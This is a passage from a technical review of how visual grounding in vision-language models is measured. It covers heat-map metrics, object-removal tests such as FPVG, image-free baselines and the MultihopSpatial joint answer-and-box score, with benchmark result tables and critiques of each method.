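| Row 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The hottest cell is on the cat, so the map passes the pointing game. But the cat's cells contain only 2.0 of the 5.0 units of heat, so the inside share is 0.40. Soft IoU is 2 / (5 + 4 − 2) = 0.29. One of the laptop's cells is one step from the box and the other three are two steps away, which gives d = (0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 2) / 5 = 1.08 and a penalty of 1.08 / 2.08 = 0.52. If one of the 0.9 cells rose to 1.0, it would tie with the cat's hottest cell, and whether the map passed could depend on an arbitrary tie-break.

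### Results on three datasets

Rajabi and Košecká tested two sizes of BLIP, a version of CLIP, and ALBEF with extra training on boxes. Flickr30K Entities links phrases in captions to boxes, and RefCOCO+ has descriptions of single objects. SpatialSense has relational captions such as "wifi router to the right of television", with boxes for the subject and the object. The table shows pointing-game accuracy as a percentage.

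| Test | BLIP-base | BLIP-large | CLIP | ALBEF with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K Entities | 60.1 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 67.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 78.8 |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 47.0 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 64.3 |
| SpatialSense, subjects | 39.8 | 49.8 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| SpatialSense, objects | 50.0 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| SpatialSense, whole captions | 47.0 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

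ALBEF had the best accuracy on every test, but it had an advantage because its extra training worked directly on the heat maps. *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (2023) describes this method as adding box supervision to the maps, and *Q-GroundCAM* explains that it raises heat inside the box and lowers it outside. The training therefore targeted almost exactly what the inside share measures. Without results for ordinary ALBEF, the study cannot show how much the boxes helped.

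The other measures give a different picture of the models.

| Test and measure | BLIP-base | BLIP-large | CLIP | ALBEF with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K Entities, soft IoU | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Flickr30K Entities, inside share | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| SpatialSense subjects, soft IoU | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SpatialSense subjects, inside share | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

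On SpatialSense subjects, CLIP beat BLIP-base by 20 points in the pointing game, meaning the hottest point of its heat map was on the subject more often. However, about 70% of the heat was outside the subject's box in both models.

On Flickr30K Entities, ALBEF scored 87.7% in the pointing game but had a soft IoU of only 0.19. Soft IoU falls when heat lies outside the box and also when the heat inside it is weak. For ALBEF, 62% of the heat was inside the box. If a single map had ALBEF's average values, the heat inside its box would average about a fifth of the maximum, and removing all the heat outside would raise soft IoU only to about 0.22. The low score therefore mostly reflects maps that highlight a small part of the object strongly and the rest weakly.

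The distance penalty is also hard to interpret because d / (1 + d) barely changes once d reaches a few dozen pixels. Every model scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on RefCOCO+, but a penalty of 0.96 corresponds to an average distance of 24 pixels and 0.98 to 49, so a small difference in penalty can mean twice the distance. Reporting d itself would be clearer.

Ties affected up to 9% of BLIP-large's maps, depending on the test, but never more than 0.3% of ALBEF's. On Flickr30K Entities, 6.7% of BLIP-large's maps had ties. That is more than the 4-point gap between BLIP-large and CLIP, but too few to have closed its 16-point gap with ALBEF.

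The whole-caption test on SpatialSense is the hardest to interpret. It counts only the subject's box as correct, so a map for "wifi router to the right of television" fails if it peaks on the television, even though a model has to find the television to judge the caption. In the subject test, the phrase "wifi router" alone may not identify which router the caption means.

### The missing match decision

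*Q-GroundCAM* used only the 1,811 SpatialSense test captions labelled true and did not record whether the models matched them to their images. It therefore measures localisation but not the gap between matching and localisation. BLIP-base's maps missed the subject 60% of the time, but that rate may have been the same whether or not the model matched the caption correctly.

The missing experiment would include the false captions and record a match decision for every item. Researchers would make one heat map for the subject's words and another for the object's words, both from the score for the whole caption, and check each against its box. They could then fill in the table of four outcomes and compare matching accuracy between items with correct maps and items without them. When a model rejects a caption, the map should come from the "no match" output, because Grad-CAM drops negative values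 and a map of the match score would leave out the evidence against the caption.

*Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers* (Khan, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring the gap by reporting both answer accuracy and pointing accuracy on GQA. ViLT had the best answer accuracy, 66.33%, but pointed to the answer object only 11.99% of the time, less often than random points (18.80%). ALBEF, trained without boxes, answered 64.20% of questions correctly and pointed to the right object 32.13% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing the centre of the image (33.30%).

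These figures are averages over the dataset, so they do not show whether ViLT located objects wrongly when it answered correctly. The scoring may also have made its localisation look worse than it was. Khan and colleagues took the hottest point from each attention head and treated the centre of those points as the model's chosen location. If half the points are on a cat on the left and half are on a laptop on the right, the centre falls on the desk between them.

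Two studies of generative models analysed right and wrong answers separately. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) measured attention to the correct box on TextVQA, where models answer questions about writing in photographs. In most layers of four models, the box received more attention than average, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper layers of several models attended more to the annotated evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

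If these maps fairly reflect what a model attends to, it can find the evidence and still answer wrongly. But counting the evidence as found whenever it gets more attention than average is a lenient test of localisation. An average can also hide right answers given with little attention to the evidence, and those are the cases that matter for the gap.

### How far a heat map can be trusted

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a heat map may not show which parts of the image the model used, as already noted for LXMERT's and CLIP's maps.

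A basic check is whether a map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, another gradient method, produced almost the same maps as before, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. These maps can outline a bird convincingly even when the network can no longer recognise one.

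Passing this test shows only that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the model, not that they are accurate. The test's result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

The choice of heat-map method can matter more than the choice of model. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to one unchanged CLIP model on Flickr30K Entities. Grad-CAM scored 40.0% in the pointing game, while Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery, two methods designed for CLIP, scored about 82%. Attention rollout scored 23.8%, but it traces attention through the layers without using the text, so it would produce the same map for "cat" and "laptop".

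Grad-CAM may do badly here because CLIP's patch vectors affect its score only indirectly. The methods that use the text differ by up to 42 points, more than the 28-point range across the models in *Q-GroundCAM* on the same dataset. Rajabi and Košecká also used a different variant of Grad-CAM for CLIP, one that averages the 300 most important channels, so their comparison of CLIP with BLIP is partly a comparison of methods.

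A heat map can also have a clear peak when the object is absent. Nautiyal and colleagues show that all four methods produce one for "car" in a picture without a car. In a larger test, they used the height of Grad-ECLIP's peak to tell absent objects from present ones. Given one random case of each, this method picked out the absent one 68% of the time for people and 75% for other objects, where chance is 50%. The pointing game leaves out absent objects, so it doesn't measure this weakness.

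Covering parts of the image gives more direct evidence of what affected an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered chest X-rays one patch at a time and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The rank correlation between a patch's effect on that preference and the attention it received was −0.10 for Google's MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers fitted doctors' outlines better than chance, so the outlines were not the reason the vision-language models' maps fitted them badly.

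On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. Attention therefore poorly predicted which parts of the image mattered, but the correlation was not consistently negative. Covering a single patch may have little effect if its neighbours contain the same information. X-rays also differ from the photographs in most matching tests.

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how tightly three models concentrated their attention and whether they answered correctly. Covering the 30% of patches that received the most attention still lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 8.2 points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. They did not compare the attention maps with object boxes for this result, so it shows that concentrated attention is a poor predictor of a correct answer, but not whether correctly placed attention is also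 a poor predictor.

### Finding locations inside generative models

Some attention heads locate objects much better than the average over all heads suggests. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 object descriptions, without the correct locations, to select heads that put a lot of attention on the image and concentrated it in one area. With just three of these heads and no further training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.5% on the RefCOCO localisation test. The map averaged over all heads was sparse and noisy.

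The same model did no better than chance on the four-option relation questions in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*. The tests used different images, but together they suggest that LLaVA can locate an object from its description and still fail to work out how two objects are arranged. A researcher who used the average attention map could wrongly blame the failure on poor localisation.

The heads have to be chosen carefully. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that an adaptation of the method that chose heads separately for each example, without calibration, did no better than noise. In *AnswerMap*'s own maps, the height of the peak did not predict whether the model needed the image to answer, so a map can have a high peak at a location that had no bearing on the answer.

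Gradients offer an alternative to choosing heads. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, start from the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of each possible token y. The method then calculates how much H would change if each image vector changed slightly. On TextVQA, the resulting regions had a mean IoU of 0.29 with the correct boxes, compared with 0.14 for an attention-based method.

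Gröpl and colleagues also gave the model enlarged crops of the regions they found. On V*, a test that requires finding small details in large images, this raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 57.6% to 73.3%. The regions evidently contained useful information, but this does not show that the model relied on them before it received the crops. It sometimes still answered wrongly when the crop showed exactly the right place.

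## Removing the relevant objects or the whole image

Researchers can remove part of a model's input and see whether its answer changes. If the model still answers "yes" to "Is the cat behind the laptop?" after a researcher deletes the cat and the laptop from the image, it didn't need them to reach that answer.

### Three runs per question

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, turned this idea into a measure called FPVG. By grounding they mean that a model bases its answer on the parts of the image that matter to the question. FPVG suits models such as LXMERT, which receive an image as a list of detected objects, because researchers can simply delete objects from the list. The model answers each question three times:

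1. with all the detected objects, giving the answer a_all
2. with only the relevant objects, giving a_rel
3. with only the irrelevant objects, giving a_irrel

The answer counts as grounded if it survives the second run and changes in the third:

FPVG = 1 if a_rel = a_all and a_irrel ≠ a_all; otherwise FPVG = 0

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a wrong answer can be grounded too. The table shows some possible results for the question "What animal is behind the laptop?", where the correct answer is "cat".

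| All objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | dog | right, grounded |
| rabbit | rabbit | dog | wrong, grounded |
| cat | cat | cat | right, not grounded |
| cat | dog | dog | right, not grounded |
| dog | dog | dog | wrong, not grounded |

The two rows for right answers without grounding describe different failures. In one, the model outputs "cat" whether or not the cat is in its input, and in the other, its answer depends on something other than the cat and the laptop.

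GQA's annotations list the objects each question concerns. Reich and colleagues treat a detected box as relevant if its IoU with one of these objects is above 0.5, and as irrelevant if it covers no more than 25% of any of them. Their main detector finds an average of 91 boxes per image, of which 5 are relevant and 62 irrelevant. The rest, which are neither, appear only in the first run.

### Results on GQA

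The table gives results for five models, in per cent. UpDn is a question-answering model that Anderson and colleagues published with their object detector. VisFIS is a training method that encourages a model to rely on relevant objects. MCAN and OSCAR+ are transformer models, and VLR uses fixed rules to look up answers in a description of the scene. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares of the four categories.

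| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Right answers not grounded | Accuracy when grounded | Accuracy when not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 58.0 | 44.3 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| MCAN | 65.8 | 44.6 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 61.9 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 50.2 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

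If grounding replaces localisation in the table of four outcomes, the gap is between 57% and 73%. All five models were 4 to 16 points more accurate when their answers were grounded. FPVG is therefore more clearly connected with correct answers than the detector labels were for LXMERT on VSR.

Most failures came from the third run. On GQA-101k, a smaller dataset drawn from GQA, UpDn kept its answer on 77.6% of questions when it received only the relevant objects. Only 17.5% of answers met both conditions, so UpDn gave the same answer in all three runs for about 60% of the questions.

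UpDn may have used the relevant objects on some of those questions. The model must still answer in the third run, and a random guess on a yes/no question repeats the original answer half the time. A language prior makes repetition even more likely, because the model may fall back on a common answer that was also correct. FPVG can therefore count an answer as ungrounded even if the model relied on the cat when it was present.

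A list of five objects is also unlike the long lists used in training, so an answer might change just because the input is unfamiliar. Keeping only the relevant objects did little harm to UpDn on average, and it scored 58.5%. MMN, a model that breaks questions into steps, fell from 68.2% to 64.4%.

Incomplete annotations also cause errors. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's shirt. If the annotation marks only that player, his teammates stay in the "irrelevant" run and still show the colour.

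The choice of detector also affects the share of grounded answers. UpDn's share rose from 25.4% to 33.2% when it used a different detector, VinVL. OSCAR+, which also uses VinVL, was more accurate than UpDn, but only 26.4% of its answers were grounded. Comparing the two models with different detectors would have hidden most of this difference in grounding.

### Checking FPVG against other measures

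To check that FPVG reflects what a model relies on, Reich and colleagues ranked the objects in each image by their importance to UpDn. They used attention, GradCAM and leave-one-out, which deletes one object at a time and measures how much the original answer's score falls. For a question with N relevant objects, they counted how many of these ranked in the top N. The table shows the average percentage of relevant objects in the top N.

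| Ranking method | Grounded answers | Answers not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9 | 26.6 |
| GradCAM | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8 | 16.0 |

All three methods ranked relevant objects higher when FPVG classified the answer as grounded, which supports the measure. But the methods differed greatly in which objects they identified as important, even for the same model and questions. A researcher who used only GradCAM would conclude that UpDn hardly ever relied on the right objects.

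Two older measures use the same three runs but track the probability p of the original answer:

sufficiency = p_all − p_rel

comprehensiveness = p_all − p_irrel

A well-grounded model should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, because the relevant objects alone should support the answer and the others should not. Researchers usually average each measure over a dataset, which can mislead. If the probability of "cat" is 0.60 with all objects, 0.59 with only the relevant ones and 0.58 with only the irrelevant ones, sufficiency looks excellent, but only because the choice of objects makes almost no difference. FPVG avoids this by requiring, for the same question, that the relevant objects alone support the answer and that the irrelevant ones do not.

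Measures based on probabilities can also miss a changed answer. If "cat" falls from 0.40 to 0.39 while "dog" rises from 0.38 to 0.41, sufficiency is only 0.01 but the answer is now "dog". FPVG has the opposite weakness. If deleting the cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.55 and the answer stays the same, FPVG records no effect, even though the cat mattered. Reporting changes in both answers and probabilities would show both effects.

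### When the usual answers change

If ungrounded answers depend on language priors, their accuracy should fall most when those priors no longer hold. GQA-101k has a shifted test set, in which the common answers to each type of question differ from those in training. Reich and colleagues report ratios of right to wrong answers, converted here to accuracies. UpDn's accuracy fell from 57% on the ordinary test to 44% on the shifted one when its answers were grounded, and from 53% to 30% when they were not. VLR, which is almost insensitive to such priors, scored about 56% overall on both tests.

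The larger fall for ungrounded answers suggests that many of them relied on priors, but changing the priors doesn't remove the gap. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) tested LXMERT on a larger shifted version of GQA. Its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 53.5%, but the share of its correct answers that were ungrounded fell only from 71% to 68%.

Reich and Schultz conclude that shortcuts are still rampant in such tests, because they count every correct answer without grounding as a shortcut. This conclusion is too strong, since FPVG also classes an answer as ungrounded when it stays the same in the third run by chance.

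Their own test, GQA-AUG, makes lucky guesses less likely. It keeps each question but edits the object being asked about so that the correct answer changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". The models received each object as a description of its name, attributes and position, so the edit changed that description rather than a photograph. LXMERT scored 42% on the original questions and 14% on the edited ones. It answered 5% of the edited questions correctly without grounding, which was about a third of its correct answers on them.

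Reich and Schultz then retrained LXMERT on corrected descriptions in which the relevant objects were always present and correctly named. Accuracy on the edited questions rose to 59%, and only 7% of the right answers were now ungrounded. Accuracy on the original questions stayed at 42%, so it did not reflect the large change in how much LXMERT relied on the relevant objects.

### Did training on relevant regions help?

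Better accuracy after training a model to use relevant regions does not prove that the model now uses them. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two methods for this kind of training, HINT and SCR. HINT trains the model so that the regions' influence on its answer matches their importance to people. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

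Both methods had improved UpDn on VQA-CPv2, a version of VQA whose common answers differ between training and testing. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with deliberately wrong regions. UpDn scored 40.1% without either method, and the table gives its accuracy in per cent with each.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
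| Random but fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random and changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The gain was the same whichever regions the model learned to use, so it can't have come from using the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training made UpDn rely less on answers that were common in the training data, which were misleading on this test. UpDn's training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On ordinary VQA data, where the common answers remain useful, both methods lowered its accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

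Another penalty uses no image regions. It pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured the gap directly, by counting right answers whose most influential region was not among the three most relevant. This was true of 70% of right answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. The versions trained on wrong regions did worse, so training on relevant regions improved grounding by this measure, but not accuracy. However, the measure depends on gradients, which the comparison of ranking methods gives reason to distrust.

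*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) offers a partial defence of such training. The detector had correctly described all the relevant objects for only about 27% of the study's GQA test questions, and a model can't learn to rely on an object that is missing from its input. On shifted test questions with complete descriptions, VisFIS raised UpDn's accuracy by 1.7 points when the models were trained with the ordinary descriptions, and by 6.3 points when the training descriptions were complete too.

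The quality of the marked regions also mattered in this experiment. Marking every box that overlapped a relevant object, whatever the box's description, more than doubled the average number of marked objects, and VisFIS then added only 3.9 points. This is evidence that VisFIS does more than suppress priors. The evidence is weaker for HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested, which added less than 2 points even with complete descriptions. On questions from the original VQA data, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit from correcting the descriptions.

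### Covering and replacing objects in photographs

Current generative models receive image patches, not a list of objects, so researchers edit the photograph itself. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. Their main test was POPE, which asks yes/no questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove.

Covering 75% of the image in black lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on POPE from 96% to 81%, and the other six models scored between 76% and 80%. Lan and colleagues consider this a small loss given how much of the image was covered. But half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and a model that answers "no" whenever it can't see the object gets all of these right. It would need to find only 62% of the objects that are present to score 81%. The uncovered quarter of the image might well show enough of the larger objects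 for the model to do that.

The edits to single objects are more informative. Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and used other models to find and outline the object. They blacked out either its exact shape or its whole bounding box, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often, in per cent, five of the models still answered "yes".

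| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The high figures for blacked-out shapes are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a black outline of a glove still looks like a glove. Blacking out the whole box removes the outline, but "yes" can still be a reasonable guess about what the box hides.

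Replacement rules out that explanation, since the new object is in plain view. The models' overall accuracy implies that they wrongly answer "yes" on unedited pictures at a rate of roughly 4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 9% for LLaVA, far below the 35% and 63% after replacement shown in the last column. The surroundings therefore seem to have contributed to many of the "yes" answers. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as a second glove elsewhere in the picture or an imperfect edit. The removed objects also suited their scenes, unlike many of the absent objects asked about in unedited pictures.

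An unchanged answer can hide an effect on the model's confidence. Lan and colleagues calculated the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Every type of edit lowered the margins, but they generally stayed well above the margins for questions asked without an image. So the models used the object, but the rest of the scene was often enough for them to still answer "yes".

Lan and colleagues also randomly dropped 75% of the image tokens after the encoder, which lowered POPE accuracy by only about three points for two of the models. They point out that the encoder may already have spread each patch's content to other tokens, so this is weaker evidence than editing the photograph.

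### Removing the whole image

Without an image, six of the seven models scored 50 or 51% on POPE, and Gemma scored 57%. The models' normal scores of 94 to 98% therefore depend on the photographs, even if not always on the object in question.

Lan and colleagues describe the image-free scores on their other tests as close to chance too, but this is doubtful for A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions normally have four options, so chance is 25%. Six models scored 46 to 51% from the text alone, more than half of the 82 to 90% they scored with the image.

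The problem is at least as large in tests with video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
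| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40 to 60% of the questions, including lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's text-only score on VideoMME from 58.2% to 44%, which is still a large share.

They identify four ways a model can answer without the video. The wording may reveal the answer, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated and one option is that it becomes more colourful. The model can use general knowledge, such as that someone climbing down a cliff relies on a rope. It can rule out implausible options, as when the choices for where a cook pours oil are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. Its answer may also be based on a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, that happens to match the video.

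A test can become easier to answer from text alone as models improve. VideoMME's designers removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without it.

An image-free score shows what a model can guess without the image, but not how it answers with it. Gemini may know that climbers use ropes and still identify the rope from the video. The score also depends on the model's default answer. Suppose "yes" is correct for 75 of 100 questions. A model that scores 80% with images but always answers "no" without them falls to 25%, a loss of 55 points. Yet always answering "yes" would score 75%, so the images may have added only 5 points. Conversely, if the correct option is always third in the list, a model that defaults to the third option scores 100% without any image.

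Results also depend on how the image is degraded or removed. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise, but never when there was no image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) uses five image controls in its tests of spatial reasoning.

### Which shortcuts removal can detect

Suppose four models correctly answer "yes" to "Is the cat behind the laptop?", each for a different reason. The table shows whether each edit should affect the answer, leaving aside lucky guesses and default answers.

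| Basis for the answer | No image | Cat and laptop removed | Cat replaced with a lamp | Cat and laptop trade places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | no | no | no | no |
| Type of room | yes | no | no | no |
| Presence of a cat and a laptop | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Arrangement of the two | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Removing the whole image reveals only the model that relies on the wording, while removing or replacing the relevant objects also reveals the model that relies on the room. But FPVG would count the third model's answer as grounded, because the model outputs "yes" when given just the cat and the laptop and "no" when given neither. This model relies on the objects' presence, the shortcut that VSR's paired photographs were designed to defeat.

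To detect it, researchers have to keep both objects and change their arrangement, as Liu, Qiu and colleagues did with computer-drawn scenes.

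## MultihopSpatial: asking for the answer and the box together

Researchers can also ask a generative model for an object's bounding box and compare the box with the model's answer. GSR-Bench (2024) does this with separate prompts for the relation and the boxes. MultihopSpatial (March 2026) requires an answer and a box in the same response and counts the response as correct only if both are right.

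### Separate scores in GSR-Bench

Rajabi and Košecká had reported that LXMERT can match images and captions correctly without localising the objects correctly, and in *GSR-BENCH* (2024) they set out to measure this in generative models. They started from What'sUp, a set of images with simple spatial captions that other researchers later used for causal tests. In its Subset A (412 images), a small object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In Subset B (408 images), one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a tabletop. The remaining 4,138 images come from COCO and GQA.

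To identify the relation, the model completed a sentence such as "The mug is (X) the table" by choosing from a list of four options. It answered each item four times, with the options in a different order each time, and the item counted as correct only if all four answers were right. Independent random guesses would all be right 0.4% of the time, but a model that always chose the same relation would score about 25%.

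The localisation test used a separate prompt for the box around each object. A box passed if its IoU with the box from the detector Grounding DINO was at least 0.5. The table gives the results for four open models as percentages.

| Model | A: relation | A: subject box | A: object box | B: relation | B: subject box | B: object box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B | 75.0 | 15.3 | 84.0 | 20.1 | 95.3 | 67.6 |
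| Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 94.2 | 19.2 | 99.3 | 60.8 | 96.6 | 73.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Yi-34B | 82.3 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 75.7 | 97.8 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Qwen1.5-110B | 93.9 | 29.4 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 98.8 | 80.1 |

On Subset A, Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B gave the right relation for 94.2% of the items but an acceptable box around the subject for only 19.2%. The study doesn't report how often it got both right on the same item, but between 75.0% (94.2 − 19.2) and 80.8% (100 − 19.2) of all items must combine a right relation with a wrong subject box. The gap, as a share of the items with a right relation, is therefore between 80% and 86%.

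Some of these failures may come from the reference boxes, which no person checked. Grounding DINO's confidence was at least 0.5 for all the tables and chairs in Subset A but for only 69% of the small subjects. Even if every low-confidence reference box was wrong and the model had boxed all of those subjects correctly, it would have located about half of the subjects, and the gap would still be at least 47%.

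The reverse happened on Subset B, where LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B boxed 95.3% of the subjects and 67.6% of the objects but scored 20.1% on relations, less than it would get by always giving the same answer. Many of these items depend on depth, which 2D boxes don't contain. When Rajabi and Košecká added estimated depths to the prompt, LLaVA-NeXT-Yi-34B's accuracy on "behind" and "in front of" rose from 64.7% to 81.9%.

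The localisation results exclude one model, InternVL-1.5, because its box output was too noisy to analyse. It averaged 85.3% on relations, about the same as the best models. Counting its unusable boxes as failures would have produced a very large gap without showing whether the model had located the objects.

### One response, two requirements

*Are Vision-Language Models robust at multi-hop compositional spatial reasoning?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents MultihopSpatial, a set of 4,500 four-option questions about 3,563 images. Ten trained annotators wrote the questions and drew a box around each correct answer. After three rounds of checking, agreement between annotators was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

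The questions combine up to three kinds of condition: an attribute such as shape, a position such as "on the table", and a relation such as "farthest from". One three-step question asks which round or cylindrical object on a table is farthest from a bicycle. The options are a cup, a tray, a flowerpot and a plate with bread. The questions are split equally among one, two and three steps. Half use the viewer's point of view, and half use that of a real or imagined person in the scene.

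The joint score, which Lee and colleagues call Acc@50IoU, can be written as

joint score = (1/n) Σᵢ [answer i is right] × [IoU of box i ≥ 0.5]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing the joint score by ordinary accuracy gives the share of right answers that the model also localised correctly, and the gap is the remaining share. The table shows some of the 37 models, with all figures in per cent. The last column gives the mean IoU over right answers only.

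| Model | Accuracy | Joint score | Right answers localised | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.7 | 40.6 | 63 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 57.9 | 11.5 | 20 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1 | 3.2 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 41.8 | 0.3 | under 1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 41.3 | 34.8 | 84 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 37.8 | 31.0 | 82 | 69.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 7th on accuracy but 29th on the joint score, while the small Qwen3-VL-4B rises from 25th to 10th. On average across the 37 models, 59% of right answers came without an acceptable box.

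### Shortcuts or trouble writing boxes

For the Gemma-3 models, Molmo2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 98% or more of the right answers were unlocalised. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models answer through shortcuts "without any spatial understanding". But the models may instead have been unable to write a good box in the requested format.

Comparing Molmo2-8B with Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct helps to test the two explanations. The table gives their scores in per cent for each type of question.

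| Steps and point of view | Molmo2, accuracy | Qwen3-VL, accuracy | Molmo2, joint score | Qwen3-VL, joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, viewer | 76.4 | 79.2 | 0.3 | 64.4 |
| One, person in scene | 32.4 | 30.7 | 0.4 | 23.5 |
| Two, viewer | 60.4 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 52.7 |
| Two, person in scene | 21.6 | 21.9 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Three, viewer | 44.4 | 42.9 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| Three, person in scene | 15.9 | 14.8 | 0.3 | 12.3 |

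Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL are within three points of each other in accuracy on every question type. If Molmo2 had no spatial understanding, its shortcuts would have to produce nearly the same results as Qwen3-VL, including which questions are hard. A simpler explanation is that the two models answer in similar ways and only Qwen3-VL writes accurate boxes.

That doesn't rule out shortcuts, because both models could be using the same ones. The annotation rules required options that nobody could eliminate from the question alone, but a model might still find cues that people miss. Running the test without images would show how often models can answer correctly from the text alone.

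Qwen3-VL's good boxes don't prove that it reasons spatially either. The prompt asks for the answer first and then the box around the chosen object, so a model that correctly guesses "tray" only has to box the tray to pass. On three-step questions from the point of view of a person in the scene, Qwen3-VL was right 14.8% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet it localised the object in 83% of those right answers. The joint score shows that a model can find the object it has named, but not that it used the object's location to choose it. It also doesn't measure whether the model found the other things in the question, such as the bicycle.

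Accuracy that far below chance suggests a systematic error. A model that reads "left" as the viewer's left when the question means the person's left would keep choosing the wrong option. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scored 43.3% on one-step questions from the viewer's point of view but only 8.1% on those from a person's point of view. Such mistakes lower the joint score even if the model locates every object perfectly.

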